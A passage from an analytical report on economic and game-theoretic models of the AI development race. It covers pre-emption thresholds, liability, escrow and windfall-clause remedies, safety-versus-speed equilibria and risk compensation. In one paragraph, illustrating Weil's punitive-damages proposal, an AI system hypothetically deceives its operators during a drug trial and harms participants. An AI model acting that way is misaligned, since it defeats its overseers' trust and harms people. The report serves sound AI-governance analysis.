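With π at 0.8 for the firm and 0.7 for its rival, and D = 10, the premium is 1. This covers the whole investment, so the threshold falls from 1.25 to zero, and the firm would deploy a system with no commercial value to keep its rival from going first. With D = 100, it would pay up to 9 on top of the investment. The people most worried about a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors.

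Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. It can be right, since going first cuts the risk from 30% to 20% if the rival really is about to deploy and is less safe. But two firms can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them is right. The premium also holds both probabilities fixed, although a firm that hurries has less time for safety research. With λ at 0.5 per year, deploying about ten months early lowers π from 0.8 to 0.7, which leaves the firm no safer than its rival.

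The formula also covers a case that Tan leaves out, in which a shared catastrophe can deter a firm because the firm believes it is more dangerous than its rival. If a firm puts its own π at 0.7 and its rival's at 0.8, its threshold is about 2.9 when D is 10, and a larger D makes it more willing to let the rival lead.

### What if waiting lowers the risk?

The shared loss cancels only if the follower faces exactly the same disaster probability as the leader. Tan ensures this by assuming that if a firm waits, its rival deploys at the moment the firm would have, after the same amount of safety research. Waiting then means losing the prize without making disaster any less likely.

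In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, a country that holds back from a first strike avoids the war, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. The prize needed to justify a strike is then [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which rises with D. This is the break-even threshold with f = 0, so the same arithmetic gives deterrence only if restraint avoids the disaster.

In an intermediate case, when one firm holds back, the other feels less hurried and takes longer over safety, which raises the probability that its deployment is safe from 0.8 to, say, 0.9. The follower's expected loss halves, and the pre-emption threshold becomes (1 + 0.1D)/0.8, which is 2.5 when D is 10 and 13.75 when D is 100. A modest gain in safety from waiting therefore makes the threshold depend heavily on the size of the disaster.

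The rival may also hold back altogether. Let a be the probability that it deploys if the firm waits, and count a world with no deployment as zero. The firm does better to deploy when

πV − (1 − π)D − I > −a(1 − π)D.

With a prize of 2, the firm deploys only if a is above 70% when D = 10, or above 97% when D = 100. At a = 100%, it deploys whatever D is, which is Tan's result. But as in the build-or-pause game, racing is more fragile when the expected loss is larger or the suicide region looks wider on Tan's graph. The calculation understates the case for waiting, because a firm that waits and finds that its rival has also waited can still deploy a safer system later.

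In Tan's model, a firm never weighs deploying today at π = 0.8 against deploying next year at a higher π. The value of the prize drifts and fluctuates over time, but Tan derives both thresholds from a single comparison at the moment of deployment and leaves the value of waiting to future research.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, mutual caution becomes stable once the shared loss is large enough, which seems to contradict Tan. Tan replies that their model describes the situation before a race begins, when countries can still choose to cooperate. In the pre-emption game, the race is already under way and each player takes its rival's acceleration as given. The two results are compatible, since the shared loss also cancels in the RAND model for a country whose rival accelerates. The models differ in whether the rival might choose not to accelerate. Tan's assumption could well fit the last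 weeks before a deployment, when a firm has good evidence that its rival is about to launch. It fits the preceding years much less well, because firms then have time to watch each other and change pace. Tan's view that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work follows from treating the rival's choice as settled, and the size of the catastrophe would not change that view.

Tan relaxes the assumption when discussing verification. If monitoring shows that the rival will be technically unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can ignore the pre-emption threshold and wait until the expected benefit of deploying outweighs the expected loss. But monitoring may also reveal that a rival is nearly ready, and a lagging player could respond by rushing out an unsafe system. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with a smaller reward for coming first.

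A lab's restraint can also lower the risk when its rivals carry on. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs whose separate systems each add to the total danger, so a lab that slows down removes part of it. In an illustrative scenario, three labs each spend half their computing power on making AI more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, the other two reduce their share only to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If all three slowed as much as the first, it would be 6%. The shared loss therefore stays in each lab's decision, but a lab that holds back alone achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

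### Making the loss count again

Even if the rival is certain to deploy, changes to the payoffs can make firms take the disaster into account. Tan measures such changes against the choice of a planner who adds the two players' payoffs together and therefore counts D twice. The planner deploys when the prize exceeds

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π,

which is 6.25 in the example with D = 10 and 51.25 with D = 100. This planner still ignores everybody except the two players. That may be tolerable if the players are the United States and China, but if they are two companies it leaves out almost all of the harm.

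One remedy is a private liability, K, that only the leader pays if its system proves unsafe. K doesn't appear in the follower's payoff, so it can't cancel, and the pre-emption threshold becomes

V = [I + (1 − π)K] / [(1 − 2f)π].

With f = 0 and D = 10, a liability of 10 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.75, the original break-even value. A liability of 20 raises it to the planner's 6.25. Tan's "double liability rule" is that the liability K must equal 2D for the leader to deploy only when the planner would. Smaller liabilities still help, in proportion to their size, so a liability of 5 raises the threshold to 2.5.

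The other remedy is to share the prize. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share very large profits from AI. The pre-emption threshold reaches the planner's when the follower's share is

f = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D].

| | D = 10 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's threshold for the prize | 6.25 | 51.25 |
| Liability that raises the pre-emption threshold to it | 20 | 200 |
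| Follower's share that does the same | 40% | 48.8% |

The required liability grows without limit as D grows, but the required share never exceeds one half. With an equal split, no prize is large enough to make leading better than following, because the follower gets the same reward without making the investment. Tan accepts that a generous share might delay deployment longer than the planner would like, but argues that this is the safer error when nobody knows D or π.

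However, the share has to go to the rival. If the leader gave 40% of its winnings to the public instead, the threshold in the example would rise only to about 2.1, because the follower would still get nothing. The sharing would also be hard to enforce, because Tan assumes that the winner gains overwhelming power, and such a winner could refuse to hand over nearly half the prize.

### Who pays after an existential disaster?

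A more obvious weakness of liability is that nobody can collect it if the disaster is existential. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that after a large enough catastrophe, either the responsible company is bankrupt or the courts no longer function. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such a company tends to take too little care, and that no commercial insurer can cover an existential risk.

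The same limit applies to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers a model law of this kind for developers of the most advanced AI. In Tan's formula, K can't exceed what the firm has to lose. If the firm has 5 to lose, the threshold is at most 2.5, even if the law makes the firm liable for more.

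Tan's solution is for developers to place capital in escrow or in a catastrophe bond before they deploy. A developer would forfeit the capital by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan concedes that no company or state could post 2D when D is the cost of global ruin, and expects the scheme to work best for disasters that people survive. But Tan argues that it would also deter the worst disasters, because they have the same cause as survivable ones and a developer can't tell in advance how bad a failure would be.

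This proposal is more practical than Tan's formula suggests. In the formula, a firm pays K only if its system turns out to be unsafe, while under the escrow scheme a firm that deploys without a certificate always pays it, so K can be smaller. In the example with D = 10, a certain forfeit of 4 raises the threshold to 6.25, which would take a liability of 20 under the formula. But a firm that gets the certificate forfeits nothing, so its threshold stays at 1.25. The scheme's effectiveness is therefore limited by the accuracy of the safety test.

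Catastrophe bonds might not work as Tan describes, either. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a version in which outside investors put up the money and lose it if a disaster occurs. The developer pays them 10% to 14% of the sum each year, and pays less if an independent index rates it as safer. This is insurance, so the developer's incentive to be careful comes from the annual payment rather than the fear of losing collateral. Five large laboratories paying about $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first. That could compensate victims of a moderate accident, but it is far smaller than any plausible value of 2D.

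Weil would instead make companies pay for catastrophic risk after near misses, while courts can still enforce payment. Suppose an AI system deceives its operators while running a drug trial, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. Split among the participants, that gives each $20 million in punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that current law usually reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and that the method fails if companies don't expect any near misses before a catastrophe.

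Another proposal, from Friedman (2025) in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, could make the shared loss cancel out again. The other AI companies would pay whatever damages the responsible company can't. In Friedman's account for Lawfare, each company's contribution would depend on its riskiness, estimated from inputs such as computing power and AI revenue. Only the difference between the leader's and follower's payments affects Tan's pre-emption threshold, so if each paid 10, the threshold would return to 1.25. Tan's model doesn't include the proposal's main advantage, which is that companies would have a reason to police each other.

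Kapelko objects that all of Tan's remedies need an authority with the power to impose them, and no such authority exists between rival states. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which an intermediary would help laboratories share computing power and data, charge them a fee for the extra risk, and spend the money on safety research. Faster research raises π, which lowers the break-even threshold towards the pre-emption threshold. With D = 10 and a follower's share of 10%, the two thresholds meet once π reaches 98.75%. If the follower gets nothing, they never meet while any risk remains. Kapelko also warns that the scheme would make matters worse if the research it funded improved AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

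The objection is weaker for companies in a single country, because their government can require them to post collateral or share their profits. It can't require the same of a laboratory abroad, and if that laboratory is the rival they fear, strict rules at home may only change who leads.

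## Teams that choose how much safety to give up

In a 2013 model, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues consider n teams competing to build an AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level σ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus σ, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − σ, which depends only on its own safety level.

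Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and both choose a safety level of σ = 0.6. The stronger team wins, and the risk of catastrophe is 40%. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting σ below 0.4, which pushes the risk above 60%.

The number μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of the safety scale. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution closes only a tenth of the gap between them.

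### What enmity measures

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

In the notation used so far, the prize V is e and the disaster loss D is 1 − e, so e equals V/(V + D). Enmity of 0.1 means a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and enmity of 1 means a disaster is no worse than losing. A low e can therefore describe teams that hate each other but fear the disaster much more. Roussel and colleagues present a disaster that outweighs the prize as a departure from the 2013 model, but a low enough e in that model has the same effect.

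### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues point out that a laboratory can be in this position even when it knows exactly what staff and money it has, because it may not know how hard AI is to build.

Suppose every team chooses the same σ, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its σ by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth σ to it and losing is worth (1 − e)σ, so the switch from losing to winning is worth eσ, and the expected gain is εeσ/μ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

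eσ/μ = 1/n, so σ = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the disaster probability is 1 − μ/(en). For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, σ is ½ and the disaster probability is 50%. If both teams took full precautions, their chances of winning would stay the same and their expected payoffs would double, but each could then gain by taking fewer precautions. Doubling μ or halving e removes the risk.

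### Why knowing more raises the risk

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium safety level is

σ = x/(en − e + 1),

with full precautions once x reaches en − e + 1. If all capabilities are public, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. To overtake a leader with safety level σ, the runner-up must go below σ − Δ. It would then expect at most σ − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − e)σ from letting the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if eσ is greater than Δ, so the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more.

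The table gives the resulting disaster probabilities for two teams, from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Enmity and μ | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about their strength. A team in that position must assume that it has an average chance of winning, and so of causing the disaster. A team that learns it is weak will rarely win, so it has little to lose by cutting corners. A team that learns it is strong doesn't become more careful to offset this. With e = μ = 1, even the strongest possible team chooses σ = ½, the same as an ignorant team. This is because stronger rivals are more careful, which brings the scores closer together,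 so a small cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals.

When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because two teams that know they are equally capable take no precautions. Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on how often races are close compared with how often every team is weak. At e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if teams know only their own capability and 9.7% if they know everyone's.

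More teams usually raise the risk. With e = μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% without information and from 66.7% to 83.3% in the other two cases. The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a lot. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the most skilled of five teams rarely has low skill.

A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, doubts that learning about one's own progress is harmful, because a laboratory's leaders may invest far more in safety once they believe their current work could be an existential risk. The objection is fair, since a team in the model does not learn how dangerous its system is when it learns its own capability.

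### What if carelessness doesn't guarantee disaster?

The formulas assume that a winner that takes no precautions always causes a disaster and that one that takes full precautions never does (p_U = 1 and p_S = 0). Armstrong and colleagues vary the number of teams, the value of skill, the enmity and the information, but not how dangerous careless development is. Their 50% therefore results from the teams' choices under that fixed assumption.

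The following extension, which is this report's own, changes the winner's disaster probability from 1 − σ to q(1 − σ). The ceiling q is the risk from a winner that takes no precautions, so it corresponds to p_U. In the case without information, a cut of ε in safety now raises the risk by only qε, and the winner collects its prize with probability 1 − q(1 − σ). The equilibrium condition becomes

e[1 − q(1 − σ)]/μ = q/n.

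The term in square brackets is the probability that no disaster happens. The equilibrium disaster probability is therefore

1 − μq/(en),

provided that the σ that solves the condition is between 0 and 1. For two teams with e = μ = 1, σ is 3/2 − 1/q and the disaster probability is 1 − q/2. At q = 2/3, σ reaches zero. Below that, the teams take no precautions and the disaster probability is simply q. The condition considers only small changes in σ, but comparing the payoffs from larger changes shows that neither team gains from those either.

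The probability of disaster thus rises with q to a peak of 2/3 and then falls to 1/2 at q = 1, because these teams take precautions only when the danger is severe. If researchers lowered the risk of careless development from 100% to 67%, the teams would drop their remaining precautions, making a disaster more likely. Any further reduction in that risk would lower the probability of disaster by the same amount, since the teams would have no precautions left to drop.

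Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the same pattern in a related model of AI companies and calls it by its established name, *risk compensation*. Safety research helps most when companies already take as much risk as is useful to them, and small improvements may achieve nothing when companies are fairly careful. But Modeling Cooperation considers a complete reversal highly unlikely in practice. A partial loss of the benefit is more plausible, because a complete reversal requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins, both of which the extension assumes.

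The ceiling also changes how information affects the disaster probability. If all capabilities are public, e = 1 and q is below 1, the runner-up would always rather win dangerously than lose. It drops all its precautions, so the leader can keep a safety level equal to its lead and still win. The average lead is one third, so the disaster probability is 2q/3. If teams know only their own capability, those with a capability below (1 − q)/q take no precautions, which includes every team when q is 50% or less. The table gives the disaster probabilities for two teams with e = μ = 1.

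| Ceiling q | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| 67% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 44.4% |
| 80% | 60% | 68.8% | 53.3% |
| 90% | 55% | 68.9% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Public information is the safest case at every ceiling below 6/7, or about 86%. In the original model, ignorant teams took precautions because each feared that carelessness would make disaster certain. When the danger is moderate, ignorant teams take no precautions, whereas a team that knows it is ahead can give up some of its lead for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' "curse of too much information" therefore depends on assuming that carelessness nearly always leads to disaster.

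A larger disaster loss makes teams careful at lower ceilings. Without information, precautions begin when q passes en/(en + μ) and are complete when it reaches en/μ. For two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | D as a multiple of V | Some precautions above | Full precautions from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 66.7% | Never |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 28.6% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 16.7% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.96% | 2% |

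If careless development carries a 10% risk, two teams still take no precautions when they consider a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. The change from no precautions to full precautions happens within a few percentage points, so two observers who disagree slightly about q could expect opposite behaviour. The ceiling at which public information stops being the safest case also falls, to about 18% when e is 0.1.

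Citing the 2013 model, Roussel and colleagues conjecture that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain. In their own model, racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. In the 2013 model with that ceiling on risk, two teams and μ = 1, ignorance is safer than public information only if a disaster is more than about 11 times as bad as winning is good. The comparison is loose because the states in Roussel and colleagues' model choose only between racing and pausing, and luck plays a part in who wins. But the 2013 result alone doesn't support the conjecture at a risk as low as 15%.

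### A race that luck can decide

In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the payoffs but let chance play a part. A team whose score is higher by k wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the original.

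Luck makes close races less dangerous because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory, so teams do less of it. Under these payoffs, two teams that know they are equally capable choose σ = 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.9, σ is 0.11 at m = 20 and 0.37 at m = 6, compared with zero in the original model.

For two states with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information above a decisiveness of about 6 and safer below it. In a noisy race, states that know they are far apart compete less, while a state that knows only its own weakness still takes risks. Having no information is always at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. The model keeps the assumption that carelessness is certain to cause disaster, and the ceiling works the same way. For two equal teams with e = 1 and m = 6, the disaster probability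 peaks at 75% when q is 75% and falls to 67% when q is 100%.

The paper illustrates its results with historical races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the two countries were closely matched, and started a space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, and most states that are openly far behind the nuclear powers have chosen not to compete.

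These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, with only one case for each combination of gap size (large or small) and information (public or private). In addition, a missile count measures how fast a country built missiles rather than how much safety it gave up.

In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a close race can be safer than a lopsided one. States in the model can delay using a technology until they understand it better. If the rivalry is bitter and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard uses the technology while it is still risky to try to get ahead, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. Knowing the size of the gap between two laboratories is therefore not enough to tell whether publishing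 it would help.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing team's precautions affect the outcome, whose safety becomes a weighted average of both teams' levels, with weight γ on the winner's. Each team then controls less of the total risk, so it makes less effort to reduce it. Without information, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by 1 − e(1 − γ). In the original model with e = μ = 1, equal weights cut σ from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise the disaster probability from 50% to 75%.

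In the build-or-pause game, danger from the loser's system made a pause easier to sustain because the second system added to the total risk, and a player could remove that extra risk by pausing. The result differs here because the two teams divide a given risk between them. The loss of safety is also small unless the teams are bitter rivals. At e = 0.1, equal weights lower the safety level by only 5%.

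Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness about capabilities early in a technology's development, when the outcome is uncertain, and secrecy near the end, when small leads decide the race. They also warn that hype can make a race more dangerous by persuading states that success is near and certain. In 2023 they gave excitement about imminent human-level AI as a possible example, citing experts who expected it to take decades, but that example is less convincing now. If the race is now in its final stages, secrecy is the better policy in their model, but the extension with a ceiling suggests that this is true only if careless development is very dangerous.

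Knowing how far ahead a rival is differs from having the rival's knowledge. In the 2013 model, the worst case would be teams that are equal and know it, since each could still win by a small margin. Gan instead considers laboratories that publish every capability finding immediately. No laboratory can get ahead, because whatever it discovers helps the others just as much, and each bears all the extra danger that its research creates. The laboratories therefore slow down to the pace they would choose together, and the final stretch of development takes 69 months instead of 18. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals. Partial openness could easily reveal who is ahead without removing the reward for being ahead.

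### Pledging the winnings

Lower enmity makes teams more careful in all three information cases. To lower it, Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and building trust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds a pledge to the model, in which every firm promises before the race to give a share τ of any winnings to good causes.

Firms may value those causes less than their own profits. Let g measure how bad a firm considers it that the money goes to the causes, on the same scale as enmity, so that at g = 0 a donation is as good as keeping the money and at g = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. The race then proceeds as if enmity were

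e(1 − τ)/(1 − τg).

In the pre-emption game, giving money to the public did little to slow the leader, because the follower got nothing from it. Here the losing firm values the causes too, so the pledge narrows the gap between winning and losing.

The paper's main example has two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 and public capabilities. By its formulas, the disaster probability without a pledge is 22.9% and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. If g is 0.2 and the firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.28, the disaster probability falls to 13.2%, and each firm's expected payoff rises to 0.67. If they pledge all of it, neither firm has a reason to cut corners, the disaster probability is zero, and each expects 0.8. Pledging the whole prize leaves both firms better off than making no pledge as long as g is below about 0.42.

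The more dangerous the race, the more firms gain from the pledge. With e = μ = 1, they would accept a full pledge to causes they considered up to 83% as bad as a disaster. This willingness is less impressive because at e = 1 a firm already regards losing to its rival as no better than a disaster.

The size of the pledge that firms need depends on the ceiling q. If the same two firms have no information about capabilities and carelessness is certain to cause a catastrophe (q = 1), they take full precautions without any pledge. If carelessness carries a 10% risk (q = 0.1), they do so only if enmity falls to 0.1, which requires a pledge of 83% when g = 0.2.

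The paper proposes that the clause take effect only if every firm signs, so that no firm gives up its winnings while a rival keeps its own. It also concludes that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. But under the paper's own condition, a leader prefers to keep a full pledge only if it would choose a safety level of at most 1 − g without one. In the main example with g = 0.2, that holds when its lead is 0.4 or less, which happens in 36% of races. In the other 64%, the leader is far enough ahead to be fairly safe anyway and would rather keep the money. It might still be willing to negotiate a smaller pledge, but the original one would have to be enforced against the firm most likely to win.

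## More firms and the conditional risk of disaster

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raised the risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), the economist Mattias Polborn finds that two competitors are usually the most dangerous number. But in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that the risk keeps rising as an industry splits into more firms.

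### Speed and safety from one budget

In the 2026 paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first but leaves less for safety. In an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita 2026), firms finish at random times, and the probability of catastrophe, conditional on AGI arriving, depends on how much the winner spent on speed relative to safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, the winner takes the prize.

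Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical number of firms above which each firm's expected payoff from AGI turns from positive to negative, though the firms still race. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the conditional risk of disaster depends on whether there are more or fewer firms than this critical number.

A small example with this structure shows how both results can arise. Its equations are an illustration and not the paper's own. Each of n firms spends a share σ of its resources on safety and the rest on speed, and its chance of reaching AGI in any year is proportional to its spending on speed. As in the extended 2013 model, the winner causes a disaster with probability p = q(1 − σ). When AGI arrives, but before anybody knows who has built it, each firm expects

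W = (1 − p)V/n − pD.

While the race is still running, its value to a firm is δW, where δ is a discount factor that is closer to 1 the sooner AGI is due. A firm that moves resources into speed is likelier to end the race now with its own victory. In exchange it gives up δW and accepts a higher risk whenever it wins. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

p = (V − δW) / [2(V + D)].

In this example, the critical number of firms, at which W is zero, is n = 2 + V/D. With V = 1 and D = 4 it is 2.25, so AGI has a positive expected value for each firm when there are two firms and a negative one when there are three. The critical number also depends on how risk responds to speed, and would be 3.5 if p rose with the square of the spending on speed.

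In the table, q is set at 50% and firms discount future payoffs at 10% a year. A firm that spent everything on speed would take four years on average to reach AGI if it had few resources, and one year if it had ample resources.

| Firms | Conditional risk, few resources | Conditional risk, ample resources | W, ample resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.2% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 0.08 |
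| 3 | 10.8% | 11.4% | −0.16 |
| 5 | 12.4% | 13.4% | −0.36 |

More resources lower the conditional risk of disaster when there are one or two firms and raise it when there are three or more. The reason involves W, the value to a firm of the rest of the race if it doesn't win this year. If W is positive, more resources bring the benefits of the rest of the race closer, so the firm is more willing to be careful. If W is negative, the firm mostly expects to suffer from another firm's win. More resources bring that closer too, so the firm becomes more eager to win first.

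Dziuda explains that firms stay in a race with a negative expected value because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and racing at least gives them a chance to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). In the five-firm example, the winner still expects a gain of 0.33, although the average firm expects a loss. Similarly, firms in Tan's pre-emption game deploy even though they would prefer that nobody did.

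Bueno de Mesquita suggests this helps explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the race, because rules that bind everyone would relieve the pressure on each firm. Tan's saviour premium, the value of beating a more dangerous rival, is another reasonable explanation.

### Risk per attempt, on arrival and over time

The conditional risk of disaster doesn't account for how soon AGI arrives. It also differs from the risk that any one firm's attempt ends in disaster, because most attempts in a crowded race don't finish first. The next table, from the same example, shows all three separately.

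| Situation | One firm's attempt causes a disaster | Disaster if AGI arrives | Disaster within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, ample resources | 4.7% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| A third firm joins with its own resources | 3.8% | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| Three firms share the resources of the original two | 3.8% | 11.3% | 10.1% |
| Two firms, few resources | 4.8% | 9.7% | 3.7% |

When a third firm joins, each firm's attempt becomes less likely to cause a disaster because that firm is less likely to win. But the conditional risk rises, and the five-year risk rises faster because AGI also arrives sooner. An auditor who assessed each firm separately could therefore report an improvement even though the overall risk had increased.

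Cutting two firms' resources to a quarter has the opposite effect. It slightly raises the conditional risk but more than halves the five-year risk, because AGI probably won't have arrived by then. If nothing else changes, the cut only postpones the danger, since the total risk approaches the conditional risk over a long enough period.

In Gan's model, laboratories risk catastrophe throughout development, whoever wins. In the baseline, the danger at a given pace is fixed for the whole industry, so adding a laboratory changes only the incentives. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan also considers a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed danger of its own. By Gan's formula, each of five laboratories then has the same incentive to race as each of two, so no single laboratory is more dangerous, but the total risk is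 higher because there are more of them. If two laboratories together carried a 50% risk, five would carry 82%.

A rule can also lower one developer's risk but raise the total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on rival countries, finds that a monthly ceiling on the leading country's risk has this effect. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, when a follower that keeps racing can catch up at a high level of capability.

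### When the loosest system sets the risk

In the model in Polborn's 2025 paper, several players develop versions of the same technology, with no finishing line, and each decides how tightly to restrict its version. For AI, the restrictions limit what a system may do independently. Looser restrictions make a system more powerful, but loosening them beyond some unknown level causes a catastrophe for everybody.

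Polborn uses the Manhattan Project as a historical example. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said that he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. That limit implies, by the V/(V + D) rule for a lone builder, a disaster about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated the chance so exactly. One early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged one ingredient of the fuel.

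Let x_i be the looseness that player i chooses, and x_max the loosest choice anyone makes. F(x) is the probability that a looseness of x is enough to cause a catastrophe. Player i's expected payoff is

[1 − F(x_max)] · [x_i^α / (x_1^α + … + x_n^α)] · V_i − F(x_max)·D.

The middle term is the player's chance of winning. The exponent α sets how much a system's power affects that chance. When α is near zero, the winner is almost random, and when α is very large, the most powerful system nearly always wins. Prizes can differ between players. Polborn sets D to 1.

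In any equilibrium without randomised choices, every player chooses the same looseness. A player stricter than the loosest could relax its restrictions a little without changing x_max, which would raise its chance of winning and leave the risk the same. It would therefore keep relaxing until it matched the loosest player. This holds even for a player that cares very little about winning, because its restraint doesn't reduce the risk while another player is looser.

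The firm with the largest prize determines how lax all the firms are about safety. Any firm that goes beyond the common level of laxity adds the same risk, but the firm with the largest prize gains the most from the better chance of winning. If that firm doesn't want to go further, no other firm does. Making a cautious firm more cautious therefore has no effect in this model.

Dropping all restrictions is always an equilibrium too, as in the build-or-pause game. Polborn concentrates on the least risky equilibrium, which the players can reach if they move one after another. When risk rises in proportion to looseness and everyone has the same prize, Polborn's formula for the disaster probability in that equilibrium is

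p = αV(n − 1) / [αV(n − 1) + n(n + V)].

The slope of the risk does not appear in the formula. If researchers made every level of looseness half as dangerous, the players would become twice as loose and the disaster probability would stay the same, provided they still had restrictions left to drop. The risk compensation described above is complete in this case.

The formula ensures only that no player gains by loosening slightly. When there are many players and power strongly affects the chance of winning, a player can gain by loosening more. For ten players with V = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 21.1%. If one player loosens by 10%, its chance of winning rises from 10% to 66% while the risk rises only to 23.2%. That player gains, so 21.1% is not an equilibrium risk. The table gives Polborn's figures and the lowest risk, calculated from the same payoffs, at which no player gains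 from a change of any size.

| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, any jump | α = 30, formula | α = 30, any jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two developers remain the worst case in these examples, but when power is decisive, adding more helps much less than the formula implies. A single developer would take no risk, because it wins anyway.

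### Why the two models disagree about numbers

In the 2025 model, a player that loosens its restrictions more than its rivals do bears all of the added risk, no matter how many rivals it has. A small advantage is also less likely to win the contest when there are more rivals. Polborn proves the result for prizes no larger than the disaster loss, because a large prize divided among many players would leave each with less to lose.

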